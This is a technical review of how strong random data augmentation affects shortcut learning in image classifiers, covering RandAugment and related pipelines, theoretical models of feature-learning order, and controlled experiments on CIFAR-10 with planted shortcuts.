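# Strong random data augmentation as a defence against shortcut features in image models

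## What shortcut features are and what random augmentation does to an image

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "cow" to a picture. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters until its average error on a large collection of labelled images is small. This is standard training, which *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) describes under its textbook name, empirical risk minimisation.

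Training does not limit which patterns the network may use. If a background or a watermark accompanies a label in most training images, detecting it lowers the error just as detecting the object would. Such a pattern is called a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. A network that relies on a shortcut feature fails on images where the feature no longer accompanies the label.

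Data augmentation means altering training images to get more varied examples from the same collection. Random augmentation changes each image with randomly chosen operations, choosing again each time the image is used, and keeps the label the same. Developers adopted it mainly to raise accuracy on ordinary test images. It may also weaken shortcuts, since a cue that keeps changing is harder for a model to use, but the operations also change the object in the image.

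### Cows, grass and watermarks

The standard example of a shortcut, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), is recognising cows by the grass around them. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can score well by detecting it, but networks that handled ordinary cow pictures failed when the cow stood on a beach. A network may also label a lush hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. In a medical case from the same paper, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

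The shape of the cow is a core feature, a pattern in the scene that defines the label. Grass doesn't define the label, but it is still a natural feature because it belongs to the photographed scene. A watermark is artificial because somebody added it to the image afterwards. A shortcut such as grass can therefore be a natural feature, and Geirhos and colleagues trace many shortcuts to natural relationships like the one between cows and grass.

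A defence that distorts images may spoil a watermark but do nothing to grass. A watermark is usually small and sits in a fixed place, while grass spreads across the frame and is made of the same sort of colour and texture as the animal standing on it. Unlearnable data are an extreme example of artificial shortcuts. They are training images to which someone has added small perturbations linked to the label, so that models trained on them fail on clean images.

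Some features are hard to classify as core or shortcut. Standard networks label an image of a cat as "elephant" when the cat's outline is intact but its surface has the texture of elephant skin. Texture is a real property of animals, and whether it counts as a shortcut depends on what people want the label to mean. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people mostly agree that shape should matter more than texture.

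An ordinary test set will not expose a shortcut, because developers usually split a single collection at random into training and test images, and the same associations hold in both. Geirhos and colleagues illustrated this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A small fully connected network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the positions varied, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Researchers therefore also test on images where the shortcut and the label disagree. Many report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut cue where the model does worst, such as cows on sand.

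*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper about choosing algorithms automatically, gives a more formal definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks during training, but carries none during deployment. Under this definition, if the animal's shape determined the label in every training picture, grass would not count as spurious because it would add no information. A network might still rely on grass because it is easier to detect. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) instead defines a shortcut only relative to a second feature, by how the model performs on samples where the two conflict. This comparison is useful here because augmentation acts on both features at once.

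### Predictive features and available features

A network may use grass to identify a cow, even when the cow is clearly visible, partly because features differ in two respects. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the training label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

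They built artificial datasets in which they could separately set how well a feature predicted the class and how available it was. Each example had a core feature and a shortcut feature, each indicating one of two classes. They made a feature more available by amplifying its signal in the input or by passing the other feature through more layers of nonlinear transformation. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data and measured any extra reliance on the shortcut as bias.

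When the core feature and the more available shortcut each matched the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the shortcut. With enough amplification, they did so even when the shortcut was the worse predictor. In one such setting, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. This bias toward the shortcut grew with network depth, and linear models showed little of it.

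The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew images with a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and made the circle larger. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, relied on the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than objects, which may be partly why they are such effective shortcuts.

Their experiment with photographs is the most relevant to augmentation. They trained ResNet-18 to classify the birds in Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs kinds of bird with land or water backgrounds, and tested it on pictures where the bird and background did not match. Accuracy rose when they shrank the background, removed patches of it or took away its colour. None of these changes altered how often the background matched the label, so editing the images was enough to shift which features the network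 used.

Random augmentation has to work in much the same way, because it keeps the labels. A watermark that accompanied "cow" before augmentation still accompanies "cow" afterwards, wherever it remains visible, but the network sees it less consistently in a recognisable form. However, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut in trained models and found that it rose with the shortcut's correlation to the label, so the two are not fully separate. A distortion that is strong enough against a weakly correlated cue may therefore be too mild against one that is nearly always right.

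### RandAugment step by step

RandAugment (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) is the usual example of strong random augmentation. It has two settings: N, the number of operations applied to an image each time it comes up in training, and M, the magnitude that all the operations share.

1. Apply the dataset's default changes. On ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, these are a random crop and a random horizontal flip.
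2. Draw one operation from a fixed list of 14, each with probability 1/14.
3. Apply it at magnitude M.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until N operations have run. The draws are independent, so the same operation can come up twice.
5. Train on the result with the original label, and start again from the original image next time.

The descriptions and ranges in the list below come from RandAugment's predecessor, *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018), which used images 331 pixels wide. RandAugment added the identity operation.

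| Operation | What it does | Range | Cue it mainly disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate | Turns the image | −30° to 30° | Position, orientation |
| Shear-x, shear-y | Slants the image along one axis | −0.3 to 0.3 | Position, outline |
| Translate-x, translate-y | Slides the image along one axis | −150 to 150 pixels | Position |
| Color | Fades or exaggerates colour | 0.1 to 1.9 (1 = original) | Colour |
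| Brightness | Darkens or lightens | 0.1 to 1.9 | Colour, tone |
| Contrast | Flattens towards grey or exaggerates differences | 0.1 to 1.9 | Colour, tone |
| Sharpness | Blurs or sharpens | 0.1 to 1.9 | Texture |
| Solarize | Inverts all pixels above a brightness threshold | Threshold 0 to 256 | Colour, tone |
| Posterize | Keeps fewer bits per pixel | 4 to 8 bits | Colour, fine texture |
| Equalize | Evens out the histogram of pixel values | None | Tone |
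| AutoContrast | Stretches the darkest pixel to black and the lightest to white | None | Tone |
| Identity | Leaves the image alone | None | None |

That makes 14 operations. Five of them move pixels, and those five also improved ordinary accuracy the most. In the RandAugment paper's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel images, adding rotation to random subsets of the other operations raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average. Each shear raised it by 0.9 and each translation by 0.4, while posterize lowered it by 0.3. These figures are for ordinary test images and don't show how each operation affects a shortcut.

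Augmentation strength, meaning how far the operations change the image, rises with both N and M. Values of M are not always comparable, because scales differ. The original scale ends at 10 in the table, although some experiments went up to 30. *RandAugment* in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, defaults to N = 2 and M = 9, but with 31 levels. If the maximum rotation is 30 degrees, M = 9 turns the image by 27 degrees on a scale from 0 to 10, but by only 9 degrees on a scale from 0 to 30.

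AutoAugment had used almost the same operations but searched for the best way to combine them. Each policy consisted of five sub-policies, each with two operations in a fixed order, and each operation had its own probability (11 options) and magnitude (10 options). With 16 operations, there are about 2.9 × 10³² possible policies. A controller network generated a policy, a small classifier was trained with it, and the classifier's accuracy on held-out images was the reward used to update the controller. The search covered about 15,000 policies per dataset and took an estimated 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.

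RandAugment dropped this search because it was complicated and took a lot of computation, and because it ran on small models and reduced datasets. The best magnitude depends on the size of both, so a policy tuned on the small task can have the wrong strength for the large one. The paper argues that the benefit of the learned policies came mostly from the variety of the images, which uniform draws also supply. Adjusting the magnitude of rotation or translation separately, instead of using the shared magnitude, changed accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, both methods reached 77.6%, against 76.3% for the default changes alone.

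RandAugment still needs some tuning. In *TrivialAugment*, Müller and Hutter (2021) tried all 90 combinations of N from 1 to 3 and M from 1 to 30 on CIFAR-10, which took 91 full training runs including the final one.

### Other pipelines and the cues they disturb

TrivialAugment needs no tuning. For each image, it picks one operation and one strength, both uniformly at random. It disturbs the same cues as RandAugment (position, colour and texture), but with only one operation per image. A wider version allows rotations of up to 135 degrees. On ImageNet, Müller and Hutter obtained 78.1% accuracy with ResNet-50, slightly above RandAugment.

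*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) runs three separate chains of one to three operations on an image, blends the results, and then blends that mixture with the original. An extra term in the training objective penalises the network for giving different predictions on the original and on two augmented versions. AugMix shifts position and texture, but a faint copy of the original image usually remains, including any shortcut cues. It disturbs colour less than RandAugment does because it omits the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations, which overlapped with the test corruptions.

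Cutout blanks a square at a random place in the image. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, wanted networks to use the whole picture instead of a few key features. They first built a version that covered the regions with the strongest network response, but found that random placement worked just as well. Cutout can hide any local cue, whether in the object or the background, and leaves colour and texture elsewhere intact. It hides a mark in the corner less often than an object in the middle, because the square's centre always lies inside the picture. On a 32×32-pixel image with a 16×16-pixel square, a pixel near the centre disappears in about 25% of views and one in the extreme corner in only about 6%.

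Two further methods are mixing augmentations, which combine two images and their labels. Mixup blends whole images, x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, and blends their labels in the same proportion, with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Colour, texture, background and object all fade by the same amount and stay in place. A watermark at 70% strength comes with a label at 70% weight, so the watermark still predicts the label.

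CutMix replaces a rectangle of one image with the matching rectangle of another and weights the labels by area, for example 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat. Yun, Han and colleagues designed it to keep the benefit of hiding regions without wasting pixels on blank squares (*CutMix*, 2019). It breaks up the background and hides parts of the object, but leaves the colour and texture inside each piece unchanged. It can also partly weaken the link between a corner mark and the label, since a mark from the dog picture may appear whole in an image labelled only 60% dog.

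Random resized crop cuts out a random part of the image and enlarges it to full size. The method goes back to *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which used patches covering 8% to 100% of the image area, with aspect ratios between 3/4 and 4/3. Allowing smaller patches makes the augmentation stronger. Cropping changes the object's position and size and how much background is visible. It can also push a network towards the wrong cue. According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), networks trained with random crops relied more on texture than those trained with centre crops, probably because a random crop often cuts through the object's outline and leaves its surface. Colour distortion and blur made networks rely less on texture.

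### A mark in the corner

Suppose every training picture of a cow has a small watermark in one corner and no other picture does. Nine of RandAugment's 14 operations do not move pixels, so the chance that the mark stays in place is (9/14)², or 41%, with N = 2 operations per picture, and (9/14)³, or 27%, with N = 3. These figures are for RandAugment alone, before any cropping. Over 180 passes through the data, the length of the ResNet-50 training on ImageNet, each cow picture would appear about 74 times with the mark in place at N = 2.

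The exact figure depends on which corner the mark is in. A comment in PyTorch's source code gives the shear in the official AutoAugment code as the matrix (1, level, 0, 0, 1, 0), which shifts each row in proportion to its distance from the top edge. The top row therefore stays in place, as the left column does under the vertical shear. A mark at the top left hardly moves under either shear, so only three operations displace it, and the share rises to (11/14)², or 62%. The share is 51% for a mark at the top right or bottom left, and the figure of 41% applies to the bottom right.

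Operations that leave a watermark in place can also change how it looks. Solarize may invert a white watermark, and a strong brightness change may nearly hide it. A translation can move the mark further into the picture, where a convolutional network can still detect it because it applies the same filters at every position. A rotation of 27 degrees usually carries the mark out of the frame. Cropping removes a mark at the very edge more often than any of these, because most random crops trim the border. In an ImageNet-style pipeline, cropping may do more against this shortcut than RandAugment does.

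If the shortcut is grass behind a cow instead of a watermark, rotating, shearing or sliding the picture leaves plenty of grass in view. The colour operations can make the grass grey or oddly bright, but they do the same to the cow. No operation on the list separates the two. That would take a targeted augmentation, such as pasting the cow onto other backgrounds, which is designed to change a known shortcut and so requires someone to have identified it first.

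RandAugment needs no such knowledge, which is much of its appeal as a defence. For the same reason, nothing in the procedure protects the core feature. A shear that displaces a watermark also slants the outline of the cow, and a blur that hides the texture of the grass also hides the texture of the cow's coat. Both features become harder to learn, and if the core feature is damaged more, the network may rely on the shortcut more than it would have without augmentation.

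## Theory: how augmentation changes which features a network learns first

Training changes a network most while it still misclassifies images. Once it classifies every training image correctly, the updates become small, and it may never learn the features it has missed. The order in which a network learns features can therefore affect which ones it learns at all. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) argue in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* that augmentation helps by changing this order.

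Two better-known explanations are that augmentation amounts to extra data and that it trains the network to ignore changes such as shifts and flips. Shen and colleagues doubt the second explanation because, even when networks are trained with a lot of shifting and scaling, their predictions can still change when an unusual image moves by a single pixel.

### Easy features and accurate features

Shen and colleagues call a feature easy if it contributes a lot to the gradient, the quantity that sets how each training step changes the parameters. They distinguish three kinds of feature:

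- **Easy and good.** The feature indicates the class correctly and is common in the training images. If most of the cows in a collection face right, the shape of a right-facing cow is such a feature.
- **Hard and good.** The feature is just as accurate but contributes little, often because it is rare. Left-facing cows are an example.
- **Easy and bad.** The feature contributes a lot but does not define the class, like the grass behind the cows.

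A network trained on these pictures can fit most of them by detecting right-facing cows and grass. It can then memorise the few that remain, such as a cow in a desert, by their incidental details.

Augmentation can make bad features harder to learn or good features easier to learn. Blurring a black-and-white picture of a cow on grass does the first, because it removes most of the grass, which is fine texture, and leaves the cow's outline. Flipping pictures at random does the second, because it makes left-facing cows as common as right-facing ones. The paper's theorems cover only the second effect. For grass and other shortcut features, the paper only sketches a proof.

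### A model of images as patches

In the mathematical model, an image is a set of P patches, each a vector of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. One patch contains yvₖ, where vₖ is one of K core features, which are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Shen and colleagues call these features views because they represent different ways the same class can appear. View k occurs in a fraction ρₖ of images.

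Another patch contains random noise of typical length σ, drawn separately for each image. The noise carries no information about the label, but a network can use it to memorise individual images. The remaining patches contain faint traces of views that point to the wrong class. These traces distinguish the network from linear classifiers, none of which can reach low error when the traces are present.

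The network has two layers. It compares each of its C filters with every patch, passes each response through a fixed curve and adds up the results. For responses below 1, the curve grows as the response to the power q, where q is at least 3, so it suppresses weak responses. Above 1, the curve is a straight line.

Such a network can fit the training set in two ways. A filter that points along the sum of all the views classifies both training images and new ones correctly. A filter that points along the sum of the training images' noise vectors, each multiplied by its image's label, is useless on new images but still classifies every training image correctly, because random vectors in very high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The outcome depends on which solution gradient descent reaches first.

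### Learning a feature before memorising the noise

The paper's example uses q = 3. Let g be the response of the best filter to view k. Ignoring constants, g grows at the rate ρₖg² early in training. It starts near σ₀, the scale of the random initial weights, and reaches 1, which is enough to classify, after a time of about 1/(σ₀ρₖ).

The response h to the noise in one particular image grows at the rate (σ²/n)h², where n is the number of training images. The factor 1/n arises because only that image increases the response, and the factor σ² because its noise vector is σ times as long as a view. The response starts at σ₀σ and reaches 1 after a time of about n/(σ₀σ³).

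The network therefore learns view k before it memorises the corresponding images if nρₖ, the number of training images that show the view, is larger than σ³. With 10,000 training images and σ = 10, the threshold is about 1,000 images, so the network would learn a view that appears in 8,000 images before memorising them, but not a view that appears in 500.

Augmentation in this model consists of K − 1 transformations that turn each view into another one. The augmented set contains the original images and all the transformed copies, nK in total, so each view appears n times and has a share of exactly 1/K. The noise in a transformed copy hardly overlaps with the noise in the original, so the copies do not speed up memorisation. All the views pass the threshold as long as n itself exceeds σ³.

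### The two theorems

Theorems 3 and 4 turn this argument into a proof under the following assumptions, again with q = 3:

- One view is common (ρ₁ stays above a constant), and each of the others is rare enough that nρₖ is far below σ³.
- σ³ is large but far below n.
- The initial weights are small, with σ₀ far below 1/σ.
- The dimension is very high, with nK far below σ₀²σ²√d.
- The traces of wrong views are weak.

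Theorem 3 covers training without augmentation. Let T be the first step at which the network classifies every training image correctly with a fixed margin. With about log d filters and a small step size η, T is about n/(ησ₀σ³) up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. At every step up to T, the error on new images satisfies

P(yF(x) < 0) ≥ (1/2 − O(1/√C)) · (ρ₂ + … + ρ_K),

where F(x) is the network's output. The network has learned the common view and does little better than a coin toss on all the others. In the paper's example the common view has a share of one half, so a network with perfect training accuracy gets about a quarter of new images wrong.

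Theorem 4 covers training on the augmented set. The network now reaches the same margin on all training images after about K/(ησ₀) steps, and its error on new images is at most nK divided by a polynomial in d. This bound shrinks towards zero as the dimension d grows.

Both results hold at a particular stopping time. A network trained for longer might still learn the rare views, although Shen and colleagues expect progress to be slow because the gradients are small by then. The proofs also assume plain gradient descent on the whole training set, with only the first layer trained.

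The condition on dimension is the furthest from practice. The analysis requires the patch dimension d to be much larger than n², where n is the number of training images. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each patch would have to contain well over 2.5 billion numbers, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The paper's example uses n = d^0.33 and K = d^0.06, which gives about 95 images and two views at d = 1,000,000. The theorems are best read as proof that the mechanism can occur, not as a prediction about any real dataset.

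Two experiments in the paper support the mechanism outside these conditions. Shen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on synthetic images of 15 pixels, in which the informative pattern could appear at any pixel. Unless the noise was very strong, adding images that all had the pattern at the same pixel did not help the network with the rarer positions, and accuracy on balanced test images stayed level or fell.

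They also built a CIFAR-10 training set in which half the images were originals and half were fixed augmented copies, one per original. Networks trained on it came close to the test accuracy of networks trained only on different originals. A single augmented copy is hardly enough to teach an invariance, but it shows the useful feature in a second position.

### A worked case with five views

The effect of balancing is easiest to calculate for a simple linear classifier, which Shen and colleagues use as a shortcut to the main quantities. It averages all the training images, each multiplied by its label, and scores a new image by its overlap with that average. View k contributes ρₖ to the score. Two independent noise vectors overlap by about σ²/√d, and averaging over n of them divides this by √n. The classifier has learned view k if

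ρₖ > σ²/√(nd).

If n = 10,000, d = 1,000,000 and σ² = 10,000, the square root of nd is 100,000, so the cutoff is 0.1. If one view has a frequency of 0.8 and four others have 0.05 each, the classifier learns the common view and misses the other four.

Balancing gives all five views a frequency of 0.2. It also multiplies the number of images by five, which lowers the cutoff to 10,000/√(50,000 × 1,000,000), or about 0.045. The classifier now learns all five.

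Accuracy changes gradually around the cutoff, and a view at 0.05 still gives the right answer about two times in three. The formula also omits a smaller source of error, the overlap between a new image's noise and the views. Including it raises the cutoffs to about 0.13 and 0.06, but the same views remain on each side.

Even in this ideal form, balancing can hurt learning because it makes the common view rarer. If σ² were 60,000, the cutoff would be 0.6 without augmentation and 0.27 with it. The classifier would learn the 0.8 view from the original images but no view from the balanced ones. Balancing can make all the views learnable only if the original cutoff is below 1/√K, which is 0.45 for five views.

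### When the operations damage the core feature

The theorems assume that a transformation always turns one intact view into another. RandAugment does not guarantee this, and most of its operations do not balance views. For example, a rotation of up to 30 degrees does not turn a left-facing cow into a right-facing one. A horizontal flip does, but RandAugment does not include it. Translations can balance positions, but may push part of the object out of the frame.

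This extension of the worked case illustrates the effect of damaging the core feature, and is not a result of Shen and colleagues. Suppose the balancing operations leave the core feature intact in only a fraction r of copies and erase it in the rest, while the noise and the label stay. Each view then has an effective frequency of 0.2r.

| Training images | Frequency of each view | Cutoff | Views learned |
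|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 once, 0.05 four times | 0.1 | 1 |
| Balanced, feature always intact | 0.2 | 0.045 | 5 |
| Balanced, feature intact in half of copies | 0.1 | 0.045 | 5 |
| Balanced, feature intact in a fifth of copies | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0 |

The classifier loses all the views once r falls below about 0.22. This is worse than using no augmentation, because without augmentation it at least learns the common view. If each operation independently leaves the feature intact with the same probability, that probability must be at least 47% with two operations per image and 61% with three to keep r above the cutoff. These figures depend on the chosen noise level, but the general pattern does not. Moderate damage to the feature has little effect while r stays well above the cutoff, but near the cutoff a small increase in augmentation strength can do a lot of harm.

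### Shortcut features in the same race

Independent noise is a poor model of grass or a watermark, which recur across many images. Shen and colleagues briefly sketch this case by adding a vector u of length 1 that appears in a fraction ρ₊ of the images in one class and a smaller fraction ρ₋ of those in the other. The network's response to u grows in the same way as its response to a view, at a speed that depends on ρ₊ − ρ₋.

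Equation (7), the formula for this growth, keeps a factor of 1/n that should cancel. If the classes are equal in size, nρ₊/2 images in one class and nρ₋/2 in the other contain the shortcut. Their labels add up to n(ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2, and this n cancels the 1/n in front of the sum. The correct growth rate is therefore (ρ₊ − ρ₋)/4 times the square of the response. The time to learn the shortcut is then about 1/(σ₀(ρ₊ − ρ₋)), and the time given in the paper is too long by a factor of n.

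The rest of the sketch fits the corrected version, because its condition for ignoring the noise uses a main term without the 1/n. With the printed rate, a network would also memorise every image before it learned a shortcut present in all pictures of one class, which contradicts the paper's conclusion.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) derive a matching rate by a different method in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. They prove that, early in training, a shortcut's influence on the output of a two-layer network grows in proportion to the difference between the two classes in the number of images containing the shortcut, divided by n.

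At the corrected rate, a view grows at ρₖ/2 times the square of its response, so the shortcut grows faster than view k if (ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2 is larger than ρₖ. Suppose grass appears in 90% of cow pictures and 10% of the others, which gives 0.4. A cow view with a frequency of 0.8 grows faster than the grass, but views with a frequency of 0.05 grow far more slowly. A shortcut can therefore do harm even if it grows more slowly than the main core feature, as long as it lets the network classify the unusual cows before the network learns what they look like.

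Learning time depends more on the shortcut's strength than on its frequency. If u has length b instead of 1, the same calculation with q = 3 gives a learning time proportional to 1/b³. Halving the shortcut's strength therefore makes it take eight times as long to learn, compared with twice as long when it is removed from half the copies. Fading the whole picture equally slows learning of the core feature by the same factor, so it gives the core feature no advantage.

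Suppose augmentation leaves the shortcut intact in a fraction s of copies and the core feature intact in a fraction r. Augmentation then shifts learning towards the core feature only when s is smaller than r. Moving a shortcut to another patch has no effect in this model, but position can still matter when it is itself the cue, as in the paper's experiment with cats and dogs.

In Yang and colleagues' model, the early influence of a core feature is proportional to its squared strength times the number of images in its class. If a dataset has 500 pictures of birds and 500 other pictures, with sky behind 475 of the birds and in 25 of the others, the bird counts for 500 images and the sky for 475 − 25 = 450. The sky therefore has more early influence once it is about 5% stronger than the bird.

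Their second theorem concerns a slightly later stage of training. It uses each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, or how much the feature varies from image to image relative to its strength. If few images break the pattern, the core feature's contribution to the output on typical images is at most about √2 times the shortcut's ratio divided by the core feature's ratio. The network can therefore rely on a shortcut that looks nearly the same in every image and make little use of an object that varies. When Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits, colour alone determined nearly all of its output for the first two passes through the data.

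Random augmentation makes a uniform watermark vary, which raises this limit and leaves room to learn the core feature. It also makes the object vary, which lowers the limit. The net effect depends on whether augmentation changes the watermark or the object more. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a related theorem for very wide networks, which states that a shortcut that is frequent and stronger than the core feature is learned faster early in training, and that its effect remains visible throughout training.

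### Why nonlinearity favours the available feature

These results give a mechanism for the finding by Hermann and colleagues that networks tend to rely on available features, sometimes at the expense of more predictive ones. In the patch model, a response grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so a small early lead widens quickly. In a linear model, each response grows at a steady rate.

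Hermann and colleagues looked for the source of the bias toward strong features by changing only the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The networks had two hidden layers, and the data had two equally predictive features, one 32 times as strong as the other. Networks with either of two common nonlinear activation functions relied more on the strong feature than linear networks did. One nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias.

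Their theory covers very wide networks with one hidden layer, whose training resembles a simpler method known as kernel regression. They measured how sensitive the learned function is to rescaling each feature. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal, whatever the strengths. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the difference between them has the same sign as

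a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂².

Here a is the strength of a feature, and μ, which rises with predictivity, is the distance of each class average from the boundary between the classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. By this formula, the less predictive feature gets the greater weight once it is about 1.24 times as strong as the other.

The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, because the difference appears only in the ninth derivative. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes little variation within each class. It does not cover the growth of the bias with depth, and the evidence for that growth is experimental. The formula is still consistent with the Waterbirds results, because it implies that weakening the background relative to the bird can reverse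 the preference.

### Limits without knowledge of the shortcut

In more recent theory, augmentation can do some damage. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies a three-layer convolutional network that learns classes with two features each, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft. Either feature is enough to identify the class. Most images show both, and a few show only one.

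When each class has two features, a network trained without augmentation learns only one of them, and its random initial weights determine which. It then misclassifies about half of the test images that contain only one feature. If cropping, colour changes or Cutout sometimes remove one of the features during training, the network has to learn both, and its accuracy approaches 100% on images with either one feature or both.

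The theorem assumes that augmentation does only limited damage to an image's features. In an image with two features, the augmentation may shrink one to less than 0.4 of the normal minimum strength, but the other must stay at full strength. For Mixup and other mixing augmentations, the sum of the loss in the original features and the gain in foreign ones must stay below 0.6, so that the original class still dominates. Random operations at high strength can break either condition.

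Both features in this model are core features, but the mathematics does not require them to be. If one were the cow and the other the grass, augmentation would lead the network to learn both. This would help it recognise a cow on a beach, where there is no grass, but would not stop it from using the grass as a feature. The theorem also does not cover images whose background strongly suggests a different class.

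Li and colleagues' experiments do not show which features the network used, because they report ordinary test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, one network's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 69.3% with random cropping and to 64.2% with colour changes.

The same difficulty affects regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training objective to discourage certain solutions. Augmentation has long counted as a form of regularisation. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses five such penalties in a linear model with three kinds of input: core features known to the developer, core features unknown to the developer, and shortcuts. The developer cannot tell the last two apart.

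Suppose the correct output is the sum of two unknown core features, and a shortcut equals that sum in training. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, is twice as large for a model that uses the two core features as for one that uses only the shortcut. An L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, is smallest when each core feature has a weight of one third and the shortcut has a weight of two thirds, so most of the prediction fails when the shortcut stops working.

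Hong and colleagues prove that L2 and its variants reduce the weight on shortcuts, whereas L1 is not guaranteed to and can increase it. But L2 also reduces the weight on unknown core features. In their synthetic tests, all the penalties worked when the shortcut was related only to known core features. When it was related to unknown ones, only a penalty based on each input's causal effect worked, and the experimenters had supplied it with nearly correct effects. When neural networks replaced the linear model, the penalties failed even in the first case.

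Results on real data were mixed. On coloured digits, a well-chosen penalty removed most of the reliance on colour. On a language task where negation words were the shortcut, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on them also reduced predictive performance. Random augmentation, which also requires no knowledge of the shortcut, faces the same trade-off.

Wrong labels add a further complication. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, derive a limit on the share of wrong labels, η, that training can tolerate for a given permitted error ε. With augmentation, the limit is

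η < (ε − LΔₓ)/(LΔᵧ),

where L measures how sharply the loss can change, Δₓ is the average distance between an image and its augmented version, and Δᵧ is the average size of the label errors. Without augmentation, Δₓ is zero. If ε = 0.5 and L and Δᵧ are both 1, the limit is 50%. An average distortion of 0.2 reduces it to 30%.

Zheng and Teng's derivation supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that augmentation makes learning less stable. Their formula comes from an upper bound on the error, and a looser bound does not show that the actual error is larger. The formula also treats all distortions of the same size, Δₓ, alike. A horizontal flip can change most of the pixels in a picture of a cow and leave the cow recognisable, so Δₓ is a poor measure of damage to the core feature.

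Augmentation can also create wrong labels. If a random crop removes the cow from an image and keeps the grass, the cropped image is still labelled "cow". Grass is then the only evidence for the label, so training on this image strengthens the shortcut that the augmentation was meant to weaken.

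## Controlled experiments with a known, visible shortcut

Researchers can test whether augmentation weakens a shortcut by creating the shortcut themselves. They add a mark to the training images, controlling its position, strength and frequency, then train the same network with and without augmentation and test both versions on images without the mark.

### A row of pixels on cats and dogs

Shen and colleagues ran such a test on the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. They generated one row of 32 random values and added it to the first colour channel of a chosen share of the training images. In cat images the row went in the upper half, for example at row 9, and in dog images in the lower half, for example at row 22. Both classes got the same values, so only the position of the row indicated the class. They then trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, in three ways:

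- **No augmentation.** The network saw the central 28×28 pixels of each image.
- **Random crop.** It saw a 28×28 part of the image, chosen again in each pass through the data. This moved the row and the animal together.
- **Moving the row only.** The row shifted up or down by at most two places, at random in each pass, and the network then saw the central 28×28 pixels. The animal stayed where it was.

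Random cropping often raises accuracy even when there is no shortcut, so an improvement in the second condition could have had several causes. The third condition rules most of them out. A cat's row that started at row 9 could now appear anywhere from 7 to 11, and a dog's anywhere from 20 to 24. The two ranges never overlap, so the row still indicated the class perfectly wherever it appeared. Accuracy on clean test images improved all the same. The row was no less predictive than before and the animals had not moved, which leaves the availability of the row as the likely explanation. (Moving the row also changes which line of the animal it disturbs, but that is one line in one of three colour channels.)

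This fits the theory of Shen and colleagues, in which the time to learn a feature is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the network treats the five possible positions as separate features, each is a fifth as frequent and takes five times as long to learn. The network then has more time to learn what cats and dogs look like.

The shift also helped with starting rows 12 and 19, where the ranges are still separate. With rows 15 and 16, the two ranges share four of their five positions, so augmentation removed most of the cue, and accuracy hardly changed as more training images contained the row. Random cropping sometimes worked better than moving the row alone. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the crop also moving useful features, which then appear more often in positions that were rare.

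A cue that consists only of position is the easiest kind for a shift to disrupt. If the rows added to cats and dogs had different pixel values, the network could have recognised each row wherever it was, and a two-pixel shift would probably have helped less.

### What an augmented image is worth

The training set of half originals and half augmented copies, mentioned earlier, was one case in an experiment on how useful an augmented copy is compared with a new photograph. Shen and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 training set at 50,000 images and varied how many were originals. With 30,000 originals, 20,000 of them had one copy each, and with 10,000 originals, each had four. For comparison, they trained other networks on the originals alone.

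Adding the copies raised accuracy considerably. When at least half the images were originals, a copy helped nearly as much as a new photograph. Shen and colleagues conclude that shifting a cat's ear by two pixels helps almost as much as showing the model a new one.

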